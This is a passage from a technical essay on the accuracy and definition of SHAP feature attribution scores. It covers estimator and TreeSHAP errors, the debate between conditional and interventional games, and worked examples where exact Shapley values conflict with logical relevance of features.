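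The 3.53 per cent figure is a harsh summary because ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a single swap between two nearly equal features counts as a failure. The pair counts are more informative. A random order would get half of the 45 pairs right on average, whereas SHAP got at least 29 right in every one of the 2,048 ten-feature instances. *Explainability is Not a Game* later summarised the experiment as suggesting "little to no correlation" between exact scores and SHAP's results, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. SHAP's orders were clearly related to the exact ones, but they still contained far too many errors for models this small.

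### What could have caused the errors?

The most obvious possible source of error is sampling too few coalitions. If Huang and Marques-Silva did this, a different setting would have avoided it. Ten features form only 1,024 coalitions, and the SHAP package includes an exact explainer that enumerates them all. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) found that this explainer handled neural networks with up to about a million coalitions in seconds.

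They don't report four details that could each matter: which explainer they used, how many background rows SHAP received, whether it explained the predicted class or a probability, and how they treated ties in the exact scores.

A small background sample would fit the results well. It would make every score slightly wrong, as observed, and could change the order of features with similar scores, as in the AND example. An explainer designed for trees could also have filled in absent features by a different rule, and so computed Shapley values for a different game.

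The table rules out the possibility that SHAP explained class 0 while the exact calculation explained class 1. That mistake would have changed the sign of every score, so ranking by signed score would have put nearly every pair of features in the wrong order, unless the features were tied. But no ten-feature instance had more than 16 of its 45 pairs wrong.

The effect of ties is harder to assess. The name of the 3Of9 dataset suggests a rule that depends only on how many of nine features equal 1. If the tree had learned such a rule, then at an instance with five 1s and four 0s, the five features would share one exact score and the four would share another, giving 16 tied pairs. A sampled background would order these pairs arbitrarily, so breaking the exact ties by feature number would produce about eight apparent errors. But 452 of the 512 instances had four or fewer errors, so either the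 trained tree was not symmetric or the comparison did not penalise ties in this way. The name mof3710 suggests a similar rule, three of seven among ten features, and there every instance had at least five wrong pairs. No rule for ties is stated, and the two datasets give conflicting evidence about whether ties added to the error counts.

A rerun could settle the matter. With all 1,024 possible inputs as background rows, the exact explainer would need about a million model runs per instance, which is quick for a decision tree. Any difference from the exact values beyond rounding would indicate a bug. If the scores agreed, the auditor could reduce the background rows and then the sampling budget, and see which change brought the errors back. The 2023 experiment shows that SHAP can misorder features even in tiny models, but it doesn't identify the cause.

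A later experiment by Létoffé and colleagues does report its settings. For logistic regression and decision trees, they used SHAP's exact explainer with the whole training set as background. However, they compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates Shapley values for a different game. On the corral dataset, the average overlap between the two tools' top features was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. SHAP enumerated the coalitions, so sampling error in SHAP can't explain that gap. The comparison therefore mainly shows the effect of the choice of game and provides little evidence about SHAP's error on its own game.

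### Faults in the software for trees

The clearest documented faults concern TreeSHAP. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presented it as an exact method that runs in polynomial time. Van den Broeck and colleagues replied that the published algorithm is "not correct as stated" and gave a small counterexample that depends on how it handles absent features. They also proved that computing exact conditional scores is #P-hard when the distribution is the observed data, so under standard assumptions no repair could make the algorithm compute those scores exactly and still run in polynomial time.

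Limited numerical precision is a separate source of error. In deep trees, TreeSHAP repeatedly subtracts large, nearly equal numbers, which can destroy most of the correct digits. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) finds that TreeSHAP becomes unstable beyond a depth of 32, and traces this to the structure of the algorithm. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) also shows that implementations differ in the Shapley values they compute.

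Checking the efficiency axiom can reveal large rounding errors, since they can make the scores add up to the wrong total. Many boosted-tree models use trees fewer than ten levels deep and should avoid these errors, but a single tree or random forest grown without a depth limit may not.

Some of the faster successors to TreeSHAP have the same weakness. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) shows that two of them, Linear TreeShap and TreeShap-K, depend on systems of equations in which small rounding errors grow into large ones. The replacement it proposes and Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoid those equations by rewriting the score as the area under a smooth curve and evaluating the curve at a few well-chosen points. In Quadrature-TreeSHAP, every factor in the calculation is positive and bounded, so the damaging subtractions never arise. Six points give acceptable accuracy, and using more than eight brings no practical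 improvement. This approach removes the rounding fault for deep trees but does not change the rule for absent features.

### Getting more from each sample

For models whose internal structure is unknown or too complex to exploit, the main progress has come from choosing coalitions better. LeverageSHAP, a 2025 modification of KernelSHAP, samples coalitions according to their leverage, which measures how strongly each one can influence the regression used to estimate Shapley values. A coalition's leverage is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions of the same size. With ten features, a given coalition of one feature is about 25 times as likely to be sampled as a given coalition of five, compared with 70 times under KernelSHAP. Medium-sized coalitions therefore get a larger share of the model runs than under KernelSHAP.

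Another improvement is to sample each coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Practitioners had known for years that this reduces the error, and Fumagalli and colleagues proved why. They split the characteristic function into two parts. The even part gives a coalition and its complement the same value, and the odd part gives them opposite values. Only the odd part affects the Shapley value. In the AND model,

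φ₁ = ½ [ v({1,2}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1}) − v({2}) ]

Any part of the value that {1} and its complement {2} share cancels in the second bracket. Here both sets have value 1/2, so the bracket is 0 and φ₁ is half of 3/4, or 3/8. Sampling each set with its complement cancels this shared (even) part automatically, so the estimator doesn't have to estimate it.

The OddSHAP estimator fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions to find the strongest interactions, then runs a regression that contains only odd terms. Its estimates converge to the exact scores as the sample grows to include every coalition.

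Fumagalli and colleagues tested these methods with about 100 coalitions per feature. The figures below are the square roots of their mean squared errors. The models' outputs have different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a column.

| Method | DistilBERT (14 features) | Cancer (30) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 1.6 |
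| LeverageSHAP | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.87 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.36 |

On the NHANES health data, OddSHAP's error is about an eighth of permutation sampling's. Permutation sampling would need roughly 60 times as many model runs to match it. OddSHAP ranked best on average across eight tasks, but RegressionMSR, which combines boosted trees with a correction for their errors, did slightly better on the language model DistilBERT.

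Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, which the table leaves out, on neural networks for which they had exact scores. They also found that TreeMSR, the tree-based version of RegressionMSR, performed unevenly on neural networks. Earlier tests on tree models had not revealed this, so an estimator's accuracy on one kind of model is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

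These methods reduce the error from sampling coalitions for any model a user can query. They don't correct the error from an unrepresentative background sample. A particular refused applicant's scores may also be inaccurate even when the average error is low.

A method can also gain speed by estimating something other than the Shapley value. Liu and colleagues propose a sampler that estimates a semivalue, a weighted average like Shapley's but with different weights for each coalition size. They prove that the sampler is unbiased for that semivalue, and they judge it by how much performance drops when they delete the top-ranked features and retrain the model. By that standard, the exact Shapley ranking came first in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. A user may reasonably prefer such a method, but its success on this test is not evidence that it estimates the Shapley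 value more accurately.

### Scores with guaranteed bounds

Ideally, an auditor would get a guaranteed limit on the error of each score. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) provides one for models that multiply the effects of their features. For example, a medical model might estimate a patient's risk relative to a baseline of 1, with one feature doubling the risk and another tripling it. The coalition values are then 1 with neither feature, 2 with the first, 3 with the second and 6 with both. The first feature adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.

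Their method, also called QuadraSHAP, gets the same number from an integral. It lets the other feature be present with probability t, which makes that feature's expected factor 1 + 2t, and averages over all t between 0 and 1:

φ₁ = (2 − 1) × ∫₀¹ (1 + 2t) dt = 2

With n features, the integrand is a product of n − 1 such factors. Evaluating it at n/2 suitable points, rounded up, gives the exact score without enumerating 2ⁿ coalitions. With fewer points, one can compute an upper limit on the error in advance from the factors.

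Mohammadi and colleagues applied this to a survival model with 396,065 features. The full calculation took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to one in a million cut the time to 0.36 seconds, and the scores differed from those of the full calculation by less than two in ten million.

The method covers Cox survival models, Poisson regression, some kernel methods and tree ensembles. It also covers logistic regression if the user explains the odds instead of the probability; computing exact scores for the probability remains #P-hard. The guarantee excludes rounding and errors from the background sample. The survival experiment used only 30 background patients. Its scores are accurate to many decimal places with those 30 as the background, but another 30 might give noticeably different scores.

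Neural networks rarely have such a convenient structure. Boetius and colleagues handle them by bounding many coalitions at once. If their method proves that learning an applicant's income raises the output by between 0 and 0.4, whichever other features are known, then the score for income must also lie in that range. To narrow the range, the method splits the coalitions into those that contain debt and those that don't. Each group carries half the total weight in Shapley's formula. If income adds between 0.1 and 0.2 in one group and between 0 and 0.1 in the other, its score must lie between 0.05 and 0.15. Further splits tighten the bounds until they meet at the exact score or time runs out.

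With 100 background rows, this method found exact scores for networks with up to 2²⁵ coalitions, about 33 million. The SHAP package's exact explainer ran out of memory beyond 2²⁰. For a network with 60 features, the new method bounded the scores to within 10 per cent of the network's output in 13 seconds, but it could not reach 1 per cent within ten minutes. For three other datasets with fewer features, it found no tight bounds.

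The number of coalitions is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to compute a network's exact scores. In one test on images of handwritten digits, Boetius and colleagues grouped the pixels into 64 blocks and replaced absent blocks with zeros. That game has 2⁶⁴ coalitions, yet the method found the exact scores in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across large groups of them. A bank whose network has up to about twenty inputs can already remove the error from sampling coalitions by using the package's exact explainer.

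## When features are correlated, which definition should the tool compute?

A better estimator brings the displayed score closer to the exact score for one game. But when features are correlated, a feature can have a score of zero in one of the conditional and interventional games and a nonzero score in the other, as the applicant's district did. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which game SHAP should use, and the answer determines whether a central shortcut in the software is a mistake.

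### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

Let R be the features outside the coalition S, and let X be a random input from the population. The three games are:

- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The conditional game replaces absent values with ones that fit the known values, while the interventional game takes them from random members of the population. The baseline game takes them from a fixed input b, the baseline, such as an average applicant or an all-black image. Many papers call the conditional game "observational" or "on-manifold" and the interventional game "marginal" or "off-manifold". The manifold is the region where real inputs lie.

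*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the conditional and interventional games using an example with two binary features. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/2, so (0,1) and (1,0) never occur. The table shows the calculation for the instance (1,1) in all three games, with (0,0) as the baseline.

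| | Conditional | Interventional | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score of x₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional and interventional scores are the same as in the loan officer's example, with income as x₁ and district as x₂. The two games differ only in v({2}), because knowing x₂ reveals x₁ in the conditional game but not in the interventional one.

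The baseline scores add up to 1 instead of 1/2 because they measure the change from an input whose output is 0. With (1,1) as the baseline, both features would score 0. Averaging over these two baselines gives 1/2 and 0, the interventional scores. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) define the interventional game as the baseline game averaged over random baselines. They prove that it equals the conditional game when the features are independent.

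They also warn that software computes yet another game if it draws each absent feature separately instead of taking them all from the same person. If the model is x₁ AND x₂ and x₂ copies x₁, the average output is 1/2 over real inputs but 1/4 over inputs whose two values are drawn separately, so even the total that the scores must add up to changes.

### One shortcut, two verdicts

Lundberg and Lee (2017) allowed the assumption that features are independent, which turns their conditional formula into the interventional one. In the copied-feature example, KernelSHAP therefore returns 1/2 and 0, whereas the paper's definition gives 1/4 and 1/4. By that definition the error is a fault in the tool, and using more coalitions or background rows will not reduce it.

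Janzing and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the model. Only the entered values cause the output, so we learn what one of them does by setting it and leaving the others alone. In Judea Pearl's notation, this is the intervention do(X_S = x_S), as opposed to observing that X_S = x_S.

Suppose a clerk at the bank types "north" into the district field for a random applicant. The applicant's other entries, including income, don't change, so they keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output is therefore E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], which is the interventional game. If the clerk instead selected applicants who live in the north, their incomes would also differ from the average, and district would get credit for the effect of income. The argument needs no assumptions about how income and district affect each other in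 the world, because it concerns only how the output depends on the entries in the form.

On this view, KernelSHAP computes the right quantity even though the 2017 paper defines the wrong one. Janzing and colleagues warned against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, because that would move the scores away from the correct answer.

They also tested both kinds of score on linear models, including 1,000 runs on smartphone motion data. They defined the correct score as a feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, and the interventional estimates came closer to it. But that formula is the exact interventional score for a linear model, so the experiment couldn't have favoured the conditional game. The case for the interventional game therefore depends on the causal argument.

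That argument is strong if the user wants to know what the model does with its inputs. But it doesn't change what the 2017 paper says, so two auditors may agree on every number and still disagree about whether the shortcut is a fault in the tool.

### Inputs that never occur

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use the conditional definition. They argue that v(S) should resemble the prediction when only the features in S are known, and that the conditional expectation is the best guess of that prediction under squared error. They write that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to draw absent values from an estimate of their distribution given the known values, for instance a multivariate normal fitted to the data. Their method came closer to the "true" scores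 in examples with dependent features, but they had defined those scores by the conditional game, so their accuracy results can't show which game to use. Neither can the linear experiments of Janzing and colleagues.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason, independent of the original definition's wording, to reject the interventional game. When features are correlated, the game evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as (0,1) in the copied-feature example. This is harmless for f = x₁, but a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and the scores then depend on that behaviour.

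They tested the objection on 10,000 synthetic data points, of which 1 per cent were outliers. Each point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest model identified every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. The interventional scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two-thirds when it was highest. The conditional scores failed far less often.

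The interventional game failed because it combined readings from points with different hidden values, which produced new outliers. This failure is better evidence than a comparison with either side's formula, because the data-generating process determines which features should rank highest. A defender of the interventional game could still reply that the forest does classify the combined points as outliers, so the scores describe the forest correctly. The remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation should describe a model's behaviour on impossible inputs.

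Because x₂ is a copy of x₁, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same output on every input that occurs. The conditional game gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1/4 each for both models. The interventional game gives them 1/2 and 0 for f, but 0 and 1/2 for g. Frye and colleagues consider such a difference misleading, since nobody could distinguish the models by their predictions on real people.

They showed that the choice of definition matters for fairness audits. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new version made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of the data. Averaged over the data, the interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores of the two versions were similar. A company could use this technique to hide a biased model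 from an auditor who relied on interventional scores.

Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite lesson from a similar case. Suppose a rule forbids a model from using a certain feature, and the model doesn't use it. The conditional game may still give that feature a large score because it correlates with others, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model broke the rule. Both warnings are sound, because an auditor using interventional scores can miss a model that reconstructs sex from other inputs, and one using conditional scores can't tell whether a model uses the sex field itself. An auditor who has to check for both direct use and reconstruction needs more than one kind of score.

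### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither game is right in general. It recommends the interventional game for explaining a particular model and the conditional game for learning about the process that generated the data.

A linear model shows how the two diverge. Let f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and take the instance (1,1,1). The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ and x₁ is independent of both, working through the conditional game gives

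φ₂ = 2 + ρ/2 and φ₃ = 3 − ρ/2

At ρ = 0.8, the scores are 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5, even though one coefficient is 50% larger than the other.

Credit can also spread to features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference from US health survey data to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. When they added body mass index as a player, the conditional game gave it credit, even though it was never an input to the model.

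For a case in which the model itself needs explaining, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting from the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This result is largely arithmetic, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the amount by which the output changes when the feature moves to its average, so no other ranking could do better on this measure. The experiment confirms that interventional scores describe how the model's output responds when features are changed, but a real applicant may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

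For the opposite case, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional scores spread credit to genes the regression had ignored, so they recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional scores did.

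However, the interventional scores recovered the true genes about as well when the model was an Elastic Net regression, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting this model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. Their rule is sensible, and it means that the same score from the same software can be correct for explaining a loan decision and wrong for studying a disease.

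### Which properties hold in which game

Shapley's axioms concern v, but a user cares about properties of the model f. In the conditional game, x₂ is not a null player of v, because revealing it changes the expected output. The null-player axiom therefore permits x₂ a score of 1/4 even though f ignores it. The next table shows whether the model's scores satisfy four properties in each game. The first three come from Sundararajan and Najmi's analysis, and the last from Frye and colleagues' argument.

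| Property | Conditional | Interventional | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that the model ignores scores 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| If the model's output never falls when a feature rises, neither does the feature's score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Features with interchangeable roles and equal values score the same | Only if their distributions match | Only if their distributions match | Yes, if their baseline values match |
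| Models that agree on all real inputs get the same scores | Yes | No | No |

The failure in the second row can be large. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model f = 100x + y with three equally likely inputs, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). The conditional score of y is about 16.1 at (1,0) and about −7.9 at (1,1). Raising y from 0 to 1 lowers its score by 24, even though it increases the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so learning that y = 0 reveals x and raises the expected output. The interventional score of y rises from −2/3 to 1/3, as it should.

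Sundararajan and Najmi also say that the conditional game violates linearity, but their example depends on changing the set of players. They explain y² with y as its only feature, x with x as its only feature, and then y² + x with both. At the instance (5,5), y's attribution is 22.5 for y², 0 for the function x, and 13.25 for the sum. If both features are players in all three games, y's attribution is 11.25 for y² and 2 for the function x, which add up to 13.25. The apparent violation comes from the problem in the first row of the table, where the conditional game gives credit to an ignored feature.

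Researchers disagree about the third row. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2, and the first is usually 2 while the second is usually 1. At the instance (2,2), the second feature gets the higher score in both the conditional and interventional games. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues consider it reasonable because the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. Janzing and colleagues seem right, since the scores explain a difference from the average.

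The conditional game has a more practical problem when features take many values. Suppose no two applicants in the training data have exactly the same income or exactly the same debt. Either figure then identifies the applicant, so every non-empty coalition has the value f(x), and all features get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this with a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten features, but after they added a little noise to the data, all ten got identical scores. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be. The identical scores are exact if the target is the conditional game for the training data alone, but they are an estimation error if the target is the conditional game for the whole population.

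Sundararajan and Najmi favour the baseline game. They prove that, apart from minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, monotonicity, the null-player property for the model itself, and independence from units such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. They also correct Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which needs a symmetry axiom in addition to local accuracy, missingness and consistency. A method that reveals the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes satisfies those three axioms but not symmetry. For example, if a model has three features and outputs 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise, this method gives all the credit to the last feature revealed.

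The uniqueness result for the baseline game takes the baseline as given, so somebody still has to choose it. A bank could usefully set the baseline age to the applicant's own age, which makes age score 0 and directs the explanation to things the applicant can change. The same method also lets the bank remove an embarrassing feature from the explanation.

### What path-dependent TreeSHAP computes

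The original TreeSHAP algorithm was supposed to compute conditional scores for models made of decision trees. To find v(S), it starts at the top of each tree. If a split uses a feature in S, the algorithm follows the branch that the instance would take. Otherwise, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training data at that split. It then adds the values from all the trees.

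The counterexample from Van den Broeck and colleagues has six data points: (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. The tree splits on x₁ and then on x₂. Suppose we know only that x₂ = 0. Two of the three matching points have x₁ = 0, so the conditional expectation is

2/3 × f(0,0) + 1/3 × f(1,0)

The algorithm reaches the split on x₁ first. Three of the six points go each way, so it gives each branch a weight of 1/2. It uses x₂ = 0 only further down the tree and doesn't revise the weights, so it returns the plain average of f(0,0) and f(1,0).

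*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* describes the hidden assumption as a Markov property along the path through the tree. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the algorithm assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". This assumption doesn't justify the algorithm's result in this example, because the tree has a separate leaf for every input and its distribution therefore matches the data exactly. The correct weights are still 2/3 and 1/3.

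The result also depends on how the tree is arranged. In the example where f = x₁ and x₂ is a copy of x₁, if the tree splits only on x₁, knowing x₂ makes no difference, and path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the interventional scores, 1/2 and 0. Another tree could split on x₂ first and then on x₁ in each branch, and still return x₁. All the training data in its x₂ = 1 branch have x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 1. The scores become 1/4 and 1/4, the conditional ones, even though the function and the data are the same. A learning algorithm would have no reason to add the second split if the copy were perfect, but it might if the copy were slightly noisy.

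*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that the game path-dependent TreeSHAP uses is in general neither the conditional nor the interventional one, and that more data doesn't bring it closer to either. The paper also constructs two trees that compute the same function, yet the algorithm ranks different features first for a substantial share of inputs. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another such pair. Frye and colleagues found that in practice the scores roughly follow the interventional ones but are skewed towards features that the trees split on early.

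The algorithm is therefore an unsound method for computing conditional expectations. One could instead define a different game for which its output is exact, but then the fault would lie in the definition rather than the tool, because the scores would depend on how the tree is stored as well as on what it predicts. The SHAP package also offers interventional TreeSHAP, which doesn't have this problem. Filom and colleagues reported in 2023 that the interventional version was the default and that the feature_perturbation setting switches between the two.

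### Grouping, splitting and causal graphs

The simplest way to reduce the conflict between the conditional and interventional games is to group correlated features and treat each group as one player. If the groups are independent, the two games assign the same value to every coalition of groups. In the copied-feature example, both give the pair a joint score of 1/2. However, grouping doesn't show how to divide the credit within a group, which is where the two games differ.

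*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) keeps the individual features but splits their conditional scores into an effect of the model and an effect of the dependence between features. In the copied-feature example, x₁ gets 1/4 because the model uses it, and x₂ gets 1/4 only because it reveals x₁. A loan officer who saw the second score labelled this way would be less likely to think the model used district.

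Causal variants are based on what would happen if somebody changed the applicant's circumstances instead of the entry on the form. The result can depend on facts that are in neither the model nor the data. In the bank example, the same model and records are consistent with two causal explanations. If people earn high incomes because they live in the north, where the jobs are, moving somebody north would raise their income, so v({district}) = 1, and income and district score 1/4 each. If people instead move north because they have high incomes, moving somebody north would not change their income, so income scores 1/2 and district scores 0.

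A related method, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If district determines income, district gets the whole 1/2 and income gets nothing, although income is the only feature that the model uses.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticise most of these games. The interventional game does not account for how changing a cause also changes its effects. The conditional game can credit an effect with its cause's influence, which they call causal reversal. Asymmetric values give a cause no share of what it contributes jointly with its effects. Their own method, DAG-SHAP, uses the arrows of a causal graph as the players instead of the features, so that a feature's direct influence on the output and its influence through other features can be credited separately. They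 show that no rival satisfies all four of the properties that DAG-SHAP does, but they selected those properties for this purpose. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring the importance of several features at once requires causal context.

These methods suit questions about what an applicant should do, whereas the interventional game covers only changes to the entries on the form. Their main weakness is that somebody has to supply the causal graph. If the graph is wrong, an applicant can get bad advice even when the software computes the scores correctly.

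### Reporting which game was used

Because no single game suits every purpose, researchers need to state which game they used when they publish a score. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution, which includes reporting choices such as the characteristic function and the reference inputs. Some applied papers already report part of this information. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) names the variant it uses and notes that one of its properties holds only for interventional scores.

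A name alone is not enough, however, because papers use the names inconsistently. The same paper treats "observational" and "path-dependent" as names for one method, although Filom and colleagues had shown that path-dependent TreeSHAP does not in general compute the conditional game. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the link between model and game "a source of controversy", and it lists Aas and Frye among the supporters of the interventional approach, although both argued for the conditional one. The word "interventional" is also ambiguous now that causal variants intervene on people's circumstances instead of on the model's inputs.

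Researchers can avoid this confusion by stating the formula for v(S), the software setting, and the background data they used. They could also run their software on the copied-feature model and report v({2}). A value of 1/2 would rule out the conditional game, and a value of 1 would rule out the interventional one.

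## Do exact Shapley values also mislead?

When features are independent, the conditional and interventional games are the same, so there is no dispute about which SHAP should compute. If the model is also small, we can compute the value of every coalition exactly, without background samples or estimation algorithms. Any misleading scores in this setting are therefore due to the definition.

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have published many such cases. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading when the scores conflict with logical relevance, only one of the standards critics have proposed.

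### Which features guarantee a prediction?

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at the instance's values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it removes the guarantee. Minimal sufficient sets are also called abductive explanations. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

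*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the definitions with a decision tree on four binary features. If x₁ = 1, the tree returns the value of x₃. If x₁ = 0, it returns 1 when x₂ or x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. At the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), the tree tests x₁, then x₂, then x₄, and returns 1.

Those three features are sufficient, but x₂ can be dropped. With x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1, the tree returns 1 whatever x₂ is, so {1, 4} is a minimal sufficient set. The tree also returns 1 whenever x₃ and x₄ are both 1, so {3, 4} is another, and there are no others. Features 1, 3 and 4 are therefore relevant, and feature 2 is irrelevant even though the tree tests it on the way to this prediction.

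We can reach the same classification by asking which changes would alter the prediction. Changing x₄ alone is enough, and so is changing x₁ and x₃ together. Neither requires a change to x₂. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, prove that a discrete feature is always relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction.

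If all 16 inputs are equally likely, Shapley's formula gives these scores:

| Feature | Value | Relevant? | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | Yes | 1/24 |
| x₂ | 0 | No | −1/12 |
| x₃ | 1 | Yes | 1/8 |
| x₄ | 1 | Yes | 7/24 |

In absolute value, the irrelevant x₂ scores twice as high as the relevant x₁. While x₄ is unknown, learning that x₂ = 0 lowers the expected output because it rules out one way of getting a 1. Once x₄ = 1 is known, x₂ makes no difference. The Shapley value averages over both situations.

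A feature's exact Shapley value can fail to reflect whether the feature is relevant. Once a coalition is sufficient to guarantee the prediction, adding more features to it cannot change the output. A feature's score therefore comes entirely from coalitions that don't guarantee the prediction, and an irrelevant feature can change the expected output of those coalitions.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

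The model with outputs −1/2, 3/2 and 1, whose scores for two binary features were 0 and 1/4, belongs to a family that *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* defines for any non-zero number α:

- f(1, 0) = f(1, 1) = 1
- f(0, 1) = 1 + 2α
- f(0, 0) = 1 − 6α

The instance is (1, 1), and all four inputs are equally likely. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees the prediction of 1, and changing x₁ always changes the prediction. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {1}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The coalition values are:

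| Known features | Inputs averaged | v(S) | v(S) when α = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 1 − α | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | (0,1) and (1,1) | 1 + α | 5/4 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = ½ [1 − (1 − α)] + ½ [1 − (1 + α)] = 0

φ₂ = ½ [(1 + α) − (1 − α)] + ½ [1 − 1] = α

With α = 1/4, the decisive feature, x₁, scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/4. With α = 100, they score 0 and 100. A user who interprets a score of 0 as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did would conclude that x₁ contributed nothing.

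The zero depends on a precise coincidence. Let the model return a when x₁ = 1, b at (0, 1) and c at (0, 0). Huang and Marques-Silva worked out the scores for this general case, which simplify to

φ₁ = (4a − 3b − c)/8 and φ₂ = (b − c)/8

The first score is 0 only if a is exactly three-quarters of b plus a quarter of c. A model trained on noisy data would almost never satisfy that condition.

The exact zero is contrived, but the irrelevant feature x₂ can outrank x₁ without careful tuning of the model. By these formulas, x₂ has the larger score in absolute size whenever a lies between b and the midpoint of b and c. If a, b and c were drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, this would happen one time in six.

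*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a version with a story attached. A college predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up, from 0 to 7. Its model uses honours status, whether the student comes from an urban household, and field of study (humanities, arts or sciences). It predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts none unless they study arts. The article compares two versions of the model, which differ only in their predictions for arts students without honours. These are the exact scores for an urban honours student in the sciences:

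| | Arts students without honours: 4 (non-urban) or 7 (urban) | Arts students without honours: 2 (non-urban) or 3 (urban) |
|---|---|---|
| Honours status | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In both versions, only honours status is relevant to this student's prediction. Yet a change that affects only students unlike her moves honours status from last to first in the ranking.

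The article calls the reason for this change inscrutable, but the arithmetic explains it. In the first version, the average prediction is about 1.42, so the model predicts that the student does fewer activities than average, and not studying arts accounts for most of the gap. In the second version, the average is about 0.92, so her prediction is slightly above it. The scores are a reasonable account of how she differs from the average student, but a poor explanation of what fixed her prediction at one.

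### How common are such conflicts?

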